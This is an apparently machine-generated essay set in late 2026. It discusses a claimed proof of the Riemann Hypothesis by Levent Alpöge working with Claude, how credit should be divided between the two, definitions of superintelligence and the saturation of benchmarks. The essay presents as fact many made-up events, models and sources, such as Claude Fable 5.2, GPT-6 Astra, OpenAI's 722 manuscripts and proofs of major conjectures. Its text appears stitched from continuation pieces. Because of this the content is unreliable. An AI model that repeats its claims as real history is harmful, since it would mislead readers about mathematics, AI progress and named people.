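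Masullo says the draft reflects 12 years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). It is 940 pages long, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Persiflage is sceptical because he had heard of earlier sweeping claims by Masullo, though he stresses that he has never met him and could be wrong. He ignores the AI-generated lists of "serious" errors that people have sent him, because ChatGPT often objects to things that are easy to fix.

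If Masullo completes the argument, it will show that a person can prove the hypothesis unaided. Claude's contribution to the other proof would be no smaller, but Wang would have to give up the idea that the problem was beyond human ability. He could still point to the difference in speed, 12 years compared with six weeks.

### Would Claude have found it without Alpöge?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues that the solution took extensive guidance from Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician. Many people on social media believed that AI had solved the problem alone, but Marcus says Alpöge did not just type in "Solve Riemann" and wait. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI mathematics, who said that "Levent made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

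Marcus is right about what happened, but he also says that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have produced the proof on its own. Testing this would require running the same model with the same computing budget but without Alpöge, preferably many times, and Marcus cites no such experiment.

Some indirect evidence supports him. Anthropic had earlier published a paper about the zeta function with Claude as its author, but Jarred Sumner, a colleague of Alpöge's, had posed the problem and guided the investigation. The paper made real progress on a related question, though Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that it brought a proof of the hypothesis no closer. Claude also judged its own prospects poorly, putting the chance of such an effort succeeding within 40 days at 0.05 percent in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. With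 odds that low, Claude had little reason to start, so someone else had to decide that the attempt was worth making.

Alpöge's record also suggests that his own contribution matters. In July he had settled the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture with a few lines of polynomials. Williams reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had released in September. Thousands of mathematicians use AI and hardly any have a similar record, but few of them work at Anthropic. Persiflage thinks Alpöge may be the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but says he can't tell how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

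One reason to doubt Marcus is that AI systems were already making progress on the problem in more than one way. By October one had proved that every non-trivial zero lies within 3/8 of the critical line, a result that Aaronson says already had most of the hypothesis's implications for number theory. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through that proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the same 1979 conjecture in complexity theory (that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different) within hours of each other. OpenAI may have hurried out a result it already had, but both companies had a proof. With two companies so close in ability, it is hard to believe that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would have taken many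 more years without one particular man.

My rough estimate is that without Alpöge there would have been no proof in November 2026, but quite possibly one within a year or two.

### Who had the decisive ideas?

Alpöge gives one example of an idea that was Claude's alone, the length of the chain of theta lifts, which he expects to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The length is less surprising than that suggests, because anyone who already believed that each lift represents one unit of multiplicity could have worked it out from Stepanov's argument. Claude was bolder in taking seriously a chain that grows without limit, and then making it work with mathematics that Alpöge hadn't mastered. He says there were tens of such moments but describes only this one, so outsiders can't judge the others.

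Alpöge writes "we" for several earlier steps, and no one can now separate his contributions from Claude's. Alpöge mostly supplied the analogy the project needed, starting from an argument in OpenAI's release, and Claude mostly carried it out. Carrying it out was substantial mathematical work. Many people had noticed that the function-field proofs ought to have a counterpart for ordinary primes, but for decades none of them could build it.

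Persiflage first described Alpöge's part using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge had found the book with the proof in it and taken it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed in a footnote that this left out Alpöge's agency, and added, "The truth is I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement." Conrad had told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one does not fully understand. Persiflage thinks this objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Credit was also easy to assign then, because the person who could explain the argument was nearly always the person who had found it.

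Computers have contributed to famous proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map if no two neighbouring regions may match. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked, over more than a thousand hours, that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. People had devised the list and the test, and the computer applied the test. Mathematicians argued bitterly about whether that counted as a proof, but they did not dispute whose idea it was.

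OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is close to the opposite case. People chose the problems and the model did nearly everything else, so "an AI solved it" is accurate for those results. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026), reports that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote that month in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which means it had some success on about one in eleven.

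The Riemann proof falls between Appel and Haken's four-color proof and OpenAI's manuscripts, but is closer to the manuscripts. Appel and Haken could have said in advance what their program would do with each arrangement, whereas Alpöge couldn't predict what Claude would suggest and can't yet explain all of it. But unlike the people who wrote OpenAI's prompts, he worked on the problem for six weeks and kept deciding what to try next.

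### What "an AI solved it" can mean

Even if mathematicians come to understand the proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute will still have to decide who receives the $1 million prize, so it has a practical reason to want to know how much of the work was Claude's. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page. He had not decided who would get the money.

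On Alpöge's account, "an AI solved it" is true if it means that a model did most of the mathematical work, including work that an accomplished number theorist could not have done himself. Nothing in the public record contradicts him. The sentence is false if it means that a model took the problem and returned a proof. Wang's phrase, "with the help of an alien mind", is compatible with Alpöge's account and, if anything, understates the model's role.

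Wang's first premise holds even if Claude didn't work alone, as long as "decisive" means that the proof would not exist without the AI. But he credits the achievement to "the models", when a person and a model together outdid every earlier mathematician. Whether such a team can count as superintelligent depends on the definition. The evidence for Claude's own superiority covers its breadth across number theory, its technical skill and its speed, but not the choice of which analogy to pursue, which Alpöge says was his.

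That gap matters most for Wang's forecast that models will "automate all of AI research", because fully automated research would have no one like Alpöge to point it in the right direction. Marcus argues that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, the process would not have needed a human guide. This is a good reply to anyone who says it has arrived, but a weaker one to Wang, who wrote "arriving" and could point to the hundreds of problems on which OpenAI's model made progress after a single prompt. He could also drop the word "all" and keep much of his forecast, since AI laboratories employ plenty of experts who could guide a model as Alpöge guided Claude.

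## What superintelligence means and which definitions the proof meets

A person and a model found the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis together, and whether that points to superintelligence depends on the definition. Most definitions require AI to outdo people at nearly everything, which no single theorem could demonstrate. The proof does meet the few definitions that require only a result people had not managed to reach, but much older machines meet them too.

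### Good and Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, a process now called recursive self-improvement. He called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed people at everything except designing machines would not set off the explosion.

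Proving the Riemann Hypothesis is one intellectual activity, so the proof can't meet Good's definition.

Most later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this definition in its collection of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks) and related ideas. A system could lag in a few areas and still meet Bostrom's definition, but proving one theorem is far from enough to meet it.

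Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence in a single domain, as long as the writer states the restriction. His example was an engineering superintelligence, which would vastly outperform the best human minds at engineering. Claude might likewise be a mathematical superintelligence. The proof supports this claim much better than the general one, but doesn't settle it. The best mathematicians also choose which ideas to pursue and explain their results to other people. Alpöge says he chose the central analogy himself, and nobody can yet explain the whole proof.

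Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Alpöge and Claude were certainly fast, but only at number theory.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds anything that exists today. Many copies of Claude working in parallel would have the right structure, but they would still need the breadth.
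- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. An idea that no person could have had would be good evidence of this. Alpöge credits Claude with tens of astonishing moments but describes only one, the length of the chain of theta lifts, and a person could have worked that out from Stepanov's argument.

### Two definitions from Google DeepMind

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. It has six levels of performance, starting at 0 for no AI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the top four. A Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

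Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid with some changes. Its version lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI, and artificial superintelligence as "not yet achieved".

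Claude is hard to place on this grid. If the task is proving the Riemann Hypothesis, Claude and Alpöge together outperformed 100 percent of humans. But Stockfish's place on the grid is based on beating strong players in many games, and a single success is much weaker evidence. If the task is proving theorems in general, a fair test would compare Claude, working without a guide, with leading mathematicians on many new problems.

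Claude isn't a narrow system either, since it also writes software and prose. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that a system's level in the general column depends on its minimum performance across the tasks. A model that is superhuman at number theory and competent at most other things therefore ranks as Competent, which seems a poor description of a model that helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the choice between only "narrow" and "general" and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Their scale would describe Claude better, but one theorem would still be little evidence of where Claude belongs on it.

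Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom also work at Google DeepMind, set a higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *From AGI to ASI*. They require superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, which excludes AlphaFold. They also compare the machine with large groups of experts instead of individuals. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

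On this one task, the proof may come close to that standard. Alpöge's timeline covers about 41 days, roughly a ninetieth of ten years. Nobody organized tens of thousands of experts to attack the Riemann Hypothesis, so we can only guess whether they would have succeeded. If Masullo can repair his draft, they probably would have succeeded, since he produced it in 12 years. Alpöge and Claude would still have been far more than ten times as fast. But the definition also requires doing this "reliably" and on "virtually all tasks", and one proof can't establish either.

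Genewein and colleagues mention an alternative definition but decide not to use it: a system is superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. The proof is evidence that Claude does not meet this definition, because adding one person seems to have made a great deal of difference.

### Looser definitions, and Wang's own

Thompson (2024), in *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, defines superintelligence as a machine that performs at the level of a human expert in practically any field. Genewein and colleagues agree that such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and ASI. The proof goes well beyond expert level, but only in mathematics. Showing that AI meets Thompson's definition would require evidence from other fields, such as medicine and law, so more theorems wouldn't be enough.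 Resolving a major mathematical conjecture is only the fifth of Thompson's 50 indicators, and he stopped tracking mathematics on his page in May 2026.

Elon Musk's definition requires much less. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test*, Musk said a proof would meet his definition because it would show AI achieving something beyond current human ability. The article still called the hypothesis unresolved in December, so its wording may be unreliable. However, its account fits Musk's post of 22 November, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," which GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) reproduces.

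The proof meets Musk's definition, but so did the computer that Appel and Haken used in 1976, because no person could have done its thousand hours of checking by hand. The definition therefore doesn't help in deciding what changed in November 2026. Giella's definition, "AI with intellect beyond human capability", has a similar problem, since it could refer to one ability or to all of them.

The press excerpts from Wang's essay don't define superintelligence. The Express Tribune says he meant AI that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field, which is close to Bostrom's definition. His warning about AI "1000x smarter" than humans in every field is about a future system.

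"1000x smarter" has no clear meaning, because intelligence has no suitable unit. IQ scores rank people against one another, with 100 as the average, so someone with a score of 200 is not twice as intelligent as the average person, and a score of 100,000 is meaningless. Speed does have a unit, and dividing 167 years by 41 days would make Alpöge and Claude about 1,500 times as fast as everyone before them, but this is unfair to the earlier mathematicians, whose work they built on. Compared with Masullo's 12 years, they were about 100 times as fast. Both figures are for one problem, whereas Wang wrote "every field".

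| Definition | What it requires | Does the proof meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities | No |
| Bostrom | Far better than humans in virtually all domains | No |
| Bostrom, restricted to mathematics | Vastly better than the best human mathematicians | Undecided, partly because Alpöge chose the direction |
| *Levels of AGI*, superhuman narrow | Better than every human at a clearly scoped task | For this theorem, yes, if a guided system counts; for theorems in general, undecided |
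| *Levels of AGI*, superintelligence | Better than every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Better than large groups of experts at virtually all tasks | No, though perhaps on this one task |
| Thompson | Expert level in practically any field | No |
| Musk | A result beyond current human ability | Yes |
| Wang's "1000x" | A thousand times smarter in every field | No, and there is no way to measure it |

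"No" in the table means that the proof doesn't establish superintelligence in that sense. Other evidence about the model might.

### The best ability, the average or the worst

The definitions differ mostly in how they combine a system's abilities. Suppose we could score an AI in every field, with 1 meaning as good as the best human. Musk's definition requires only the highest score to be above 1. Good's requires even the lowest score to be far above 1, and Bostrom's allows exceptions in only a few fields. The proof is excellent evidence about Claude's highest score but weak evidence about its lowest.

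One could also take an average. Genewein and colleagues use a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = the sum over all tasks μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum includes every task a computer could set. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected success at task μ, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Genewein and colleagues use it mainly to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum.

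A single task can also add very little to the score under this formula. Specifying the Riemann Hypothesis and the rules for checking a proof of it would surely take more than 100 bits. Its weight is therefore below 2^(−100), less than one part in 10^30, and going from certain failure to certain success would raise the score by less than that. The proof is important for an average only if a system that can produce it can usually do many other tasks too.

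### Hard cases

Stockfish is stronger than any human chess player, but hardly anyone would call it superintelligent without adding "at chess". Chess programs also show that people can often follow superhuman performance, which complicates Wang's talk of an "alien mind". Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, notes that people who watch the games of AlphaZero, another superhuman program, can mostly see what it is doing, because the game limits how strange a good move can be. Davidmanheim contrasts this with a superintelligence that could become impossible to understand. The Riemann proof seems closer to the chess case because, although it is enormously long, every step follows rules that people wrote.

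A large team of mathematicians can also do what no individual could, as about a hundred did in the original classification of finite simple groups. Good's definition excludes such teams only because it specifies a machine. Bostrom noted that present-day humanity might count as nearly superintelligent by Pleistocene standards, and he avoided calling it superintelligent now by requiring a system to vastly exceed anything that currently exists. The strongest point in Wang's favour is that the whole profession had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, so the proof meets a collective standard of difficulty.

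A program that proved theorems better than anyone but couldn't do anything else would be superhuman but narrow. It could still be very powerful, because some problems in cryptography and engineering reduce to proofs, and Bostrom thought superintelligence in one domain could be important for reasons like this. Such a program could have written Alpöge's Lean files, since nothing in them shows whether their author can also diagnose an illness or run a company. Inferring general superintelligence from the proof therefore requires further facts about Claude.

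A person worked with an AI on the proof, but Good's definition requires the machine to surpass people by itself. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly reserves "full AGI" for autonomous systems that work "with no needed help or oversight". Counting teams of people and machines would make the test too easy, since people with computers have outperformed people without them for decades.

Such partnerships might develop as they did in chess. In the mid-2000s, people working with chess programs could beat the strongest programs playing alone, but a grandmaster now adds almost nothing to a good engine. If mathematics follows the same course, it would be sensible to call AI superintelligent at mathematics once a partner like Alpöge no longer improves the results.

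### The case that the ability is general

The proof draws on a lot of mathematics. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says it needed "far more than I had imagined would be necessary as a student" and describes "all of number theory's beauty brought together". Few number theorists master all the areas involved, as Alpöge's own difficulty with automorphic forms suggests. Claude also had to understand his vague intuitions, turn them into precise mathematics, and write a vast amount of working code, which a program that only proved theorems could not have done.

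Related models have done very different kinds of work. Thompson lists results that Anthropic reported in November for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes. It also designed three working electronic devices, including their circuit boards, casings and software, from a one-paragraph prompt. One engineer used it to coordinate more than 1,000 AI agents, which built a prototype operating system from an empty folder in eight days. Mythos 5.2 accurately modelled the shells of 28 of 34 viruses.

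These may not be achievements of the model that proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that Alpöge used one of Anthropic's unreleased models. That model is probably at least as capable as Fable 5.2 in most respects, but Anthropic could have trained it especially heavily on mathematics. The argument is still persuasive within its limits, because Anthropic's methods clearly produce models with a wide range of abilities, and it would be surprising if the one best at mathematics were an exception.

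Producing expert work across much of what people are paid to do doesn't establish superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since human experts produce expert work too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best defence of requiring no more generality than this, on the grounds that demanding some further kind looks like putting metaphysics ahead of an obvious fact. This is a good argument for calling a model AGI, or for saying that it meets Thompson's definition.

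### The case against

Most of the examples outside mathematics show good professional work done unusually fast. Human engineers routinely design circuit boards and have written far better operating systems than the eight-day prototype. The black-hole results are more like the Riemann proof because the problems were open, but theoretical physics of this kind is also close to mathematics.

AI models also still fail at some tasks that people do well. In the clearest of Thompson's late-2026 examples, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets for Mercedes-Benz with a 96 percent success rate. A factory worker who failed once in 25 attempts would be doing poorly. Whether this counts against superintelligence again depends on the definition, because *Levels of AGI* excludes physical tasks, while Wang wrote "every field".

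In another example, 48 AI agents searched laser scans of about 1,200 square kilometres of Mexican jungle in November and reported finding an unrecorded Maya site. Thompson withdrew the discovery from his list after learning that Estrada-Belli and colleagues had mapped the site in 2025. The agents had searched the literature but missed the paper. A specialist in such surveys would probably have known about it, but Mexico's national archaeology institute had no record of the site either, so the mistake was not unique to AI.

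*Levels of AGI* counts metacognitive tasks as part of generality, and Claude did badly at judging its own abilities. According to Mowshowitz, it gave an effort like Alpöge's very low odds of success and called any estimate above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated". It later recognized that its biggest mistake was failing to consider that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Human forecasters also did poorly, so this is another weakness where people did not clearly do better.

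People still direct much of the research. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that human researchers set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. This may partly be habit, since few people would let an expensive model choose its own projects. But Alpöge also describes his choice of direction as essential to the proof.

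Anthropic has also made its models more uneven on purpose. Thompson reports that during training the company limited two of Fable 5.2's abilities that most directly speed up AI development to about the level of Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer can hold some abilities back while others improve, one can't infer a model's general level from its best result. But Anthropic would have had no reason to limit those abilities unless it expected them to improve along with the rest. The example therefore supports both the view that abilities tend to improve together and the view that some can improve without others.

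In people, mental abilities usually go together, so someone who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly learn bookkeeping. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason like humans. If she is right, the pattern in people is a poor guide to what else Claude can do.

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Both sides therefore rely heavily on examples, such as Wang's choice of a theorem or a sceptic's choice of metal brackets. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that whoever makes a claim about AGI can choose the tasks and change them afterwards. There is strong evidence of superhuman results in mathematics and broad competence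 elsewhere, but not that Claude surpasses the best people in nearly every field. The examples of failure are too few to show how far behind it is.

### Does superintelligence arrive on a date?

Commentators in November chose different turning points. Wang traced the change back to December 2024. Häggström had called 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". By 22 November he was considering moving that title to the day of Alpöge's announcement. Musk declared on the same day that superintelligence had arrived. VentureBeat wrote on 27 November that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". The same sentence didn't specify the threshold and denied that the world was in a "post-human Singularity".

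The available measurements look more like a steady rise. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites figures from the AI evaluation group METR on the length of software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. This length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. At the recent rate, it grows roughly eightfold to sixteenfold a year, but even growth this fast provides no natural threshold. Someone who chooses tasks that take a day will get an earlier date than someone who chooses tasks that take a month.

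How abrupt the arrival is also depends on the definition. On Musk's definition, superintelligence arrived long ago, with the first superhuman result. If it requires a high average, the date depends on the chosen cut-off. If it requires superiority in nearly every field, it arrives only when AI surpasses humans even in fields where its progress is slow. Mathematics is likely to be one of the fields where AI progresses fastest, because computers can check proofs, so even a spectacular result there is a poor guide to that date.

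The question is still meaningful without an exact date. A child becomes an adult at no exact moment, but a five-year-old is clearly a child and a forty-year-old clearly isn't. Similarly, a system that outperformed the best doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists would be superintelligent by any reasonable cut-off, and Stockfish would not.

The change could still be quick enough to look like a single event. If AI systems started improving themselves as rapidly as Good expected, they might go from doubtful cases of superintelligence to obvious ones within months. Genewein and colleagues can't rule out continued acceleration, but they suggest that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step. Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but accepts that the proponents are right about the direction. He thinks the sceptics' best arguments show at most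 that superintelligence will come more slowly, and be more uneven and less powerful, than its proponents expect. Such a sceptic could agree with Wang that superintelligence "is arriving" and still expect it to take decades.

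## Why benchmarks run out and what an unsolved problem can measure

Wang's choice of a theorem over the usual benchmarks makes sense if those benchmarks have become too easy for models. The most famous ones have, but some others haven't, and a single unsolved problem is a seriously flawed replacement.

### How a benchmark saturates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict a model's score on a benchmark with a short formula:

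score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they vary a lot. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This puts all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one unit of ability is roughly the difference between those two models. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these scores:

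| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, but going from 4 to 5 adds only about one. On a 100-question test, one point is one more right answer, and luck typically moves a score of 98 percent by more than that. An advance as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might therefore not show up in the score.

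The curve is just as flat at the bottom. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. A benchmark distinguishes models only while their scores are in the middle of the range. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models improve by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, they would take eight years to climb from 10 to 90 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Most benchmarks saturate much sooner, so their slopes must be steeper. A slope of 4 would shorten the climb to two years.

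Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent three years later, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

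Leaked questions can raise a model's score without improving its ability. Once a test's questions and answers are online, they can end up in the model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Outsiders can seldom detect this from the score alone, but a score of 97 percent on MMLU would reveal it, because the model would have to be reproducing mistakes in the test's answer key.

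### What has run out and what has not

Mathematics benchmarks ran out quickly. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues still judged the hardest benchmarks to be well beyond the best models, though they suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of tests on which hardly any model had done well. One of those benchmarks was Tier 4, the research-level part of FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research group Epoch AI. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI declared the test saturated. No single model had necessarily solved every problem in one run, so a Tier 4 score may still show how consistent a model is, but it can no longer show that a model has solved something beyond the reach of earlier ones.

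The International Mathematical Olympiad also has little room left to measure improvement in AI systems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The organizers write new problems every year, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. But in most years a few human contestants get full marks, so even a perfect score would not rank a machine above them.

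By the spring, the leading models had similar scores in science and programming. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates score about 65 percent in their own field. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 94.6 percent, and all the leading models were between 91 and 95 percent, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*. Mythos Preview led the next two by less than half a point, which is less than one question. It also scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the most widely quoted programming test.

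Models still have plenty of room to improve on other benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, written with help from 14 specialized companies. Its results, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), clearly separate the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering.

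Combining benchmarks also helps. Epoch AI uses the method of Ho and colleagues for its Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the index gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On the mathematics tests alone, Astra scores a record 170, but on the software tests it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. The overall score does not show this kind of difference, and Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can fully describe a model. The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests, because a benchmark that every model gets nearly all of right adds almost nothing to it.

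So benchmarks in general are not saturated, although Wang would be right about nearly all the ones that a newspaper reader has heard of. The tests that models still fail involve ordinary professional work, which is where his forecast most needs support, and proving a theorem in number theory can't substitute for passing them.

### One unsolved problem as a test

The Riemann Hypothesis avoids the worst faults of benchmarks. It had no answer key that Claude could have memorized or that could have contained mistakes, and Lean checked the proof. Whoever writes an ordinary benchmark question already knows the answer, but nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis. Solving an open problem is therefore much stronger evidence than another point on GPQA Diamond that AI can contribute to something people had been unable to do.

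The Riemann Hypothesis is, however, a very crude measure of ability. No AI system or mathematician had proved it before 20 November 2026, so for 167 years it could not distinguish the best mathematicians from anyone with no mathematical ability. Partial results help a little. The AI proof from earlier in the autumn, which placed every non-trivial zero within 3/8 of the critical line, could count as partial credit, since nobody had previously ruled out zeros from any strip of fixed width. But that gives the scale only two steps, and no one knows how far apart they are in difficulty.

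The problem's difficulty, D in the formula, is also unknown. The long record of human failure shows that the problem is hard for people. It may be less hard for a system that has mastered every branch of number theory, just as multiplying two 50-digit numbers is far easier for a computer than for a person.

Even if D were known, one pass would be weaker evidence than it seems. At a slope of 1, a system with ability two units above the problem's difficulty solves it 88 percent of the time, and a system two units below solves it 12 percent of the time. A pass is therefore about seven times as likely from the stronger system, which is good evidence but doesn't rule out the weaker one. If the weaker system tries 20 independent problems of this difficulty and its owner announces only the successes, the chance of at least one success is 92 percent. This selective reporting matters less for the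 Riemann Hypothesis than for most theorems, because hardly any other problem is as famous, so Anthropic had few equivalents to choose from. It matters a good deal when someone points to an impressive result that nobody had been waiting for.

The usual remedy is to repeat the test, but the proof is now public, and future models will probably be trained on it. Only models that finished training before 20 November can still be tested fairly on this problem. Rerunning the one that Alpöge used would be expensive, but it would measure how often the model succeeds, and a test of Marcus's view would require it anyway. The public record is compatible with one proof in a hundred runs or with ninety, and those rates would support very different conclusions about the model.

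A pass also gives only a lower limit, showing that Claude and Alpöge together could do at least this much, but not how much more they could do. Upper limits come from failures, which are getting scarce, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues. A company that wants to show that its model is too weak to be dangerous needs tests that the model fails. A lower limit is enough for Wang's claim about mathematics, but he also needs one for other fields, and the proof doesn't provide it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, which suggests caution about assuming that other fields are keeping pace.

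*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the best case for relying on a single success. It argues that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a small increase in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. It also argues that for something like scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is already transformative, and a higher rate is a bonus. This is right about theorems, because a proof needs to work only once before everyone has it, however many attempts failed first. But the argument doesn't apply to jobs where every failure does harm. A surgeon who performs one extraordinary operation and botches the next nine should not be operating, and a model that runs a company's experiments also has to be reliable. Wang's premise is therefore sound as a test of whether AI can make discoveries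 at all, but weak as a test of whether it can take over whole fields of work.

### Many open problems instead of one

A large set of open problems has the same main advantage as the Riemann Hypothesis, which is that no answer key exists, but it gives a score instead of a single pass or fail. Epoch AI has such a benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. OpenAI's October release was in effect a much bigger benchmark of this kind, with solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent.

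A score of nine percent is useful because it can distinguish the model from a better one. With a slope of 1, the formula puts the model 2.3 units below the difficulty of the set. A model one unit better would score about 22 percent, and with 4,000 problems, luck could not explain the difference. Most of those problems came with a single prompt, so the result is also better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do without someone like Alpöge.

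There are drawbacks. "Progress" is much vaguer than a pass, and OpenAI picked the problems. A set of open problems also gets harder as the easier ones are solved and drop out, so a score of 9 percent will mean more next year than it does this year. Keeping the original list would hold the difficulty steady, but the solved problems would then have published answers, which could leak as they do with ordinary benchmarks. One could estimate each problem's difficulty separately, as testing agencies do for exam questions, but that requires several models to solve some of the same problems. For the hardest ones, the only data are many failures and perhaps one success.

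### How long a task AI can finish

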